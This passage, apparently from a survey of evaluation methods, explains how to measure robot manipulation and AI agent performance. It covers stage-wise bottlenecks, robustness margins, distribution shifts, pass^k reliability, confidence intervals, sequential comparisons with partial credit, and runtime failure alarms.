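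A checker can enforce only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The first version of NAVSIM, for example, did not check whether the car obeyed red lights. Likewise, if nobody writes down that the ice-cup robot must keep the kitchen floor dry, a wet floor won't lower its score.

### Finding the weak stage

In *DuoBench* (2026), Jülg, Bien and colleagues test robots with two arms on eleven tasks, each divided into stages. They report the *stage-conditional pass rate*, which is the chance that a run reaches the next stage if it has reached the current one:

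$$\rho_k=\Pr(\text{reaches stage }k+1\mid\text{reached stage }k).$$

The success rate is the product of these rates, and the stage with the lowest rate is the *bottleneck*. For the ice-cup robot, this is pouring, at 60%. Making the other three stages perfect would raise the robot's success rate only from 54% to 60%, while raising pouring alone to 95% would bring it to 86%.

Other ways of counting can point to the wrong stage. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, reports the share of all runs that complete each subtask. For the ice-cup robot, these shares would be 98%, 93%, 56% and 54%. The lowest share is for putting the cup back, which the robot does well whenever it gets that far. The drop from 93% to 56% shows that the third subtask is the problem. Counting where runs end can also mislead. If 50 of 100 runs fail at lifting and 40 of the remaining 50 fail at pouring, lifting ends more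 runs, although pouring is much harder, with a failure rate of 80% compared with 50% for lifting.

A surgical robot is a real example of a similar pattern. According to *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), it reached the needle every time, picked it up in 90% of those runs, and regrasped it in 66.7% of the runs that got that far, so it completed all three steps in 60% of all runs. Cowling's success rate among rollouts in which the arm started is also conditional.

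Jülg and colleagues ran three policies 300 times on each simulated task. In 17 of the 33 combinations of task and policy, the bottleneck was a stage that required a new grasp. When two arms had to carry a pot or tilt a maze, the weak point was their coordinated movement after the grasp.

How a task is divided into stages is partly a choice, and in the real-robot tests a person had to judge the stages. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (2025) proposes using a vision-language model as the judge, which saves labor but adds the model's own mistakes. The order of the stages also matters. *RealDexUMI* (2026) counts a later subgoal only if the robot has completed all the earlier ones, and does not average the subgoals as if they were separate trials.

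A robot can also lose progress it has made. In DuoBench a run's stage never falls, so a robot that lifts the cup and then drops it keeps its credit for lifting. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) instead estimate at every moment how close the robot is to finishing (*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*). Their estimate gets worse when a bowl slips from the gripper and better when the robot picks it up again. They also point out that a run stopped by the clock looks the same in the data as one that would never have succeeded. If a stopped run passed through a situation that also occurred in a successful run, their method uses the successful run to estimate how close it was. This measures the robot's ability more fairly, but if the deadline is part of the task, finishing late is still a failure.

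### How narrowly a run passes

The 60% pass rate for pouring doesn't show how bad the failures are. Suppose the cup's rim must be inside the edge of the sink whenever the cup is tipped. The smallest distance between rim and edge in each of five pours might be 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.3 cm, where a negative number means the rim was outside. Three of the five pass, and aiming one centimeter further in would fix the others. The distances could also be 6, 5, 5, −20 and −25 cm. The pass rate would still be 60%, but the robot would sometimes be pouring in the wrong place.

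These distances are *robustness* scores, the same quantity that Zoellner and colleagues used to keep a can upright. The score for an "always" condition is its value at the worst moment, and the score for an "eventually" condition is its value at the best moment, as in Innes and Ramamoorthy's formula loss. When two conditions must both hold, the combined score is the lower of the two.

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) gives the example of a path through a grid that must reach a goal within nine steps and stay at least one cell away from any red cell. One path reaches the goal in time but scores −1 on the distance rule, because it crosses red cells and its distance from them falls to zero, one less than the rule requires.

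Taking the lowest score across conditions can give a result that depends on the units. For example, an angle might score lower than a distance measured in millimeters but higher than the same distance in centimeters. Averaging the scores is worse, because large margins on some conditions can hide a failure on another. Puranic and colleagues rank demonstrations by a weighted sum of scores, but they also check separately that each demonstration meets the requirements that must always hold.

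### Altering the start

Everything so far describes runs from the usual starting positions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tested what happens when one thing changes. They ran a policy called GR00T N1.5 on four simulated household tasks, with 20 starting arrangements for each. They repeated every run with the same objects and the same random numbers, but with the robot's base moved and turned, the camera rotated, the light dimmed or the images blurred. The table shows the effect of moving the base, where the size of the shift is the standard deviation of a random offset:

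| Shift of the base | Success rate (%) | Runs that changed from success to failure | Runs that changed from failure to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | | |
| 2 cm and 2° | 66.3 | 14 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| 5 cm and 5° | 58.8 | 19 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| 10 cm and 10° | 47.5 | 24 of 80 | 3 of 80 |

Comparing matched runs reveals changes that don't appear in the success rate. The smallest camera rotation left the success rate unchanged, but four of the 80 runs changed from success to failure and four changed from failure to success.

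Measuring success at each stage under altered starting conditions can show which part of a task a change damages. If moving the ice-cup robot lowered its pouring rate from 60% to 40%, its overall success would fall from 54% to 36%. A drop in its lifting rate from 98% to 65% would have the same effect on overall success but would need a different fix. In the household tests, a moderate camera rotation and a slight blur each lowered success by 18.8 percentage points. Among the runs that newly failed, 4 of 21 (19%) failed before completing the first stage with the rotated camera, compared with 8 of 22 (36%) with the blur. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The result for the strongest blur is much clearer, since all 59 newly failed runs failed before completing the first stage.

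Wang and colleagues chose the four tasks from 16 because the policy had succeeded in at least 12 of 20 normal runs. Success in those selection runs also averaged 73.8%, so the baseline may come from the same runs. That would make the baseline slightly too high and the losses slightly too large. The effect is probably small, because dimming the light changed success by no more than 2.5 points. Two other policies succeeded in only one and two of 40 normal runs, too few to measure a loss, so the results cover a single policy.

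### Succeeding every time

Pass@k, which requires only one success in $k$ tries, makes sense if a checker can pick out the good answer, but a customer whose refund went wrong gets no benefit from the tries that would have gone right. As *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains, the benchmark τ-bench therefore introduced a measure written pass^k, the chance that all $k$ tries succeed. With $c$ successes in $n$ trials of a task, the usual estimate is

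$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials gets 15/70, or 21%, for four tries.

The two measures can differ greatly. If runs are independent, the ice-cup robot has a 98% chance of at least one success in five tries and a 5% chance of five successes. But the runs may not be independent. If the robot always succeeds from 54% of cup positions and never from the rest, five tries from the same randomly chosen position will all succeed 54% of the time. Telling these two cases apart requires repeated runs from the same position.

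In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow written rules, such as a refund policy or a fee for changing a flight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as well suited to reliability tests because explicit rules make violations measurable. According to *CAST* (2026), the benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. These tasks needed repairs, and *SEATauBench* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, uses retail and airline tasks that other researchers had corrected that year. An error in a task can make a good agent fail every time, which looks the same as a consistent weakness in the agent.

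*E-Bench* (2026) reports recent results for agents that change data in realistic products. The agent has to make exactly the right changes and gets no partial credit. Each agent tried every task three times:

| Agent | At least one success (%) | Three successes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 87.6 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 57.6 |

Kimi-K3 therefore solved about 29% of the tasks on some tries but not others, and never solved about 12%. It succeeded in 73.8% of all tries. If every task had been equally hard and the tries independent, only 40% of tasks would have been solved on all three tries. In fact 58.8% were, so many of the failures fell on the same tasks.

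Models can be unreliable on short tasks too. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Each of the five got at least some answers right in every family, so their failures don't come from a complete inability to do the task.

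Vision was the main weakness, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. The test exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries.

### How many rollouts are enough?

A robot that succeeds in 54% of runs may succeed in seven of its first ten, or in three. The table gives 95% intervals, calculated by a method (Wilson's) that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments:

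| Rollouts | Successes | Interval for the true success rate | Interval if every rollout succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% | 72% to 100% |
| 25 | 14 | 37% to 73% | 87% to 100% |
| 100 | 54 | 44% to 63% | 96% to 100% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval on a success rate takes about four times as many rollouts. A robot that succeeds in all of ten rollouts could still fail a quarter of the time in the long run. In the household tests by Wang and colleagues, the policy rinsed the sink successfully in all of its first ten runs but in only four of the next ten.

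Uncertainty about the success rate of a single run also grows when that rate is used to predict several runs. After 54 successes in 100 rollouts, the chance of five successes in a row could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, even if the runs are independent.

Finding a weak stage can take fewer rollouts than measuring success precisely. Suppose 24 of 25 ice-cup runs pass the lift, 23 of those reach the sink, 14 of those pour well, and all 14 put the cup back. The interval for reaching the sink is 80% to 99%, and for pouring it is 41% to 78%. The intervals don't overlap, so pouring is clearly the weaker of the two stages, even though the overall success rate is still very uncertain. A weak final stage would be harder to find because fewer runs reach it.

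*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on a lower limit on the success rate, since someone deciding whether to use a robot needs that figure. For ten successes in ten runs, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit of 74% with 95% confidence. The paper uses a tighter method that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. If that number is 0.5, the limit rises to 79%. The method's limits are correct exactly 95% of the time, but two people with the same data can get different limits. If the random number is above 0.95, the limit after ten successes is 100%, which is not credible for a particular robot.

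These calculations assume that the runs don't influence each other and that conditions stay the same. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a test that continues into sunset, when the light changes from run to run. They also recommend fixing the number of runs in advance, because an evaluator who stops after a lucky streak will overestimate the success rate.

### Comparing policies with partial credit

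Fixing the number of runs in advance can waste many of them when one policy is obviously better. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a comparison method that lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of runs and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It also accepts partial credit, such as the share of subtasks a robot completed.

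The method tests whether a new policy is better than an old one. It keeps a running number $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, with scores between 0 and 1, it updates

$$X\leftarrow X\,\big[1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big].$$

The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts and is chosen using only earlier pairs. The new policy is declared better when $X$ reaches 20. $X$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the new policy. If the new policy isn't better, the bets aren't favorable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays.

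Suppose that neither robot finishes the ice-cup task, but the new one always completes one more of the four stages than the old one. If the test scores success, every difference is zero and $X$ stays at 1 however many pairs are run. Scoring progress instead makes every difference 0.25, and with $\xi=1$ the test reaches a decision after 14 pairs.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing results for policies with and without pretraining. The table gives the number of runs per policy before a decision. The success column uses STEP, the best method they tested for success-or-failure scores.

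| Task | Partial credit | Success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping vegetables (simulated) | 38 | 154 |
| Putting away a container (simulated) | 33 | 169 |
| Clearing a counter (real robot) | 16 | 23 |
| Cutting an apple (real robot) | 29 | no decision after 50 |

Partial credit reduced the total number of runs from 1,280 to 598 across five simulated tasks, and from 376 to 286 across five real-robot tasks. An older method given partial credit needed 604 and 260 runs respectively, so most of the saving here comes from partial credit, not from N-SCORE.

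However, partial credit measures average progress, so it can favor a robot that succeeds less often. The ice-cup robot completes 75% of its stages on average. Another robot that always passed the first three stages but put the cup back properly only 40% of the time would complete 85%. With enough runs, N-SCORE would correctly show that the second robot makes more progress, even though it succeeds in 40% of runs and the first succeeds in 54%.

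In DuoBench's simulated maze task, two arms have to lift a maze and tilt it until a ball reaches the goal. Two policies, ACT and X-VLA, had the same average progress, 0.71 out of 1, but ACT succeeded in 8% of runs and X-VLA in 2%. Both usually managed to hold the maze but then failed to guide the ball to the goal. Someone who saw only the progress scores would think that the policies were equally good and that both had mostly solved the task.

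*RoboEval* (2025), which also measures progress, smoothness and coordination, found that success rate was still best at distinguishing between policies. It judged this by dividing the spread in the policies' scores by their mean, which favors measures with low averages. Even so, progress is most useful alongside the success rate, particularly when the last stage is what matters to the user.

### Alarms during a run

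All these measurements describe a policy before anyone relies on it. An alarm has to predict during a run that the run will fail, early enough for a person to step in. Training one on examples of failure is difficult because policies can fail in so many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues show a single policy failing in different ways to put a square on a peg. The square slips out early or late, lands at various angles, or stays on the table. Their alarm therefore learns only from successful runs and reacts to situations that don't resemble them.

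But a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar situation. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to avoid false alarms by requiring two warning signs at once:

- **Unfamiliar observations.** A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. On unfamiliar observations, it reproduces them badly, so its error measures how unusual the situation is.
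- **Scattered actions.** The policy generates many possible plans for the same moment. If it can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the plans form two tight groups, which is harmless. The alarm responds when the plans are spread out without clear groups.

The alarm adds up each sign over a short period and goes off when both totals exceed their limits. Römer and colleagues set the limits using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each task on a real robot. Across five tasks, the alarm caught 91% of failures, on average at 30% of the maximum run length. It also went off in 35% of successful runs. With stricter limits, it went off in 16% of successful runs, but it caught only 72% of failures and took until 47% of the maximum run length.

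Whether a 35% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often the robot succeeds. In 100 runs of the ice-cup task, such an alarm would catch about 42 of the 46 failures and interrupt 19 of the 54 successes. For a robot that succeeds in 95% of runs, it would catch four or five failures and interrupt about 33 successes, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be false.

Römer and colleagues prove a limit on the rate of false alarms in familiar conditions, but the proof doesn't cover the type of threshold that gave the 91% result. They also chose that type and the length of the period based on how well each worked in the same tests, so performance on a new task may be somewhat worse.

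This kind of alarm can miss a failure in which the policy's inputs and predictions look normal. If an arm stays at rest because its policy confidently predicts no movement, the camera image is familiar and the plans all agree. The same is true of a robot that pours before it reaches the sink because it learned to do so from its demonstrations. Checking the task's conditions during the run would catch the early pour, and a timer would catch the motionless arm.
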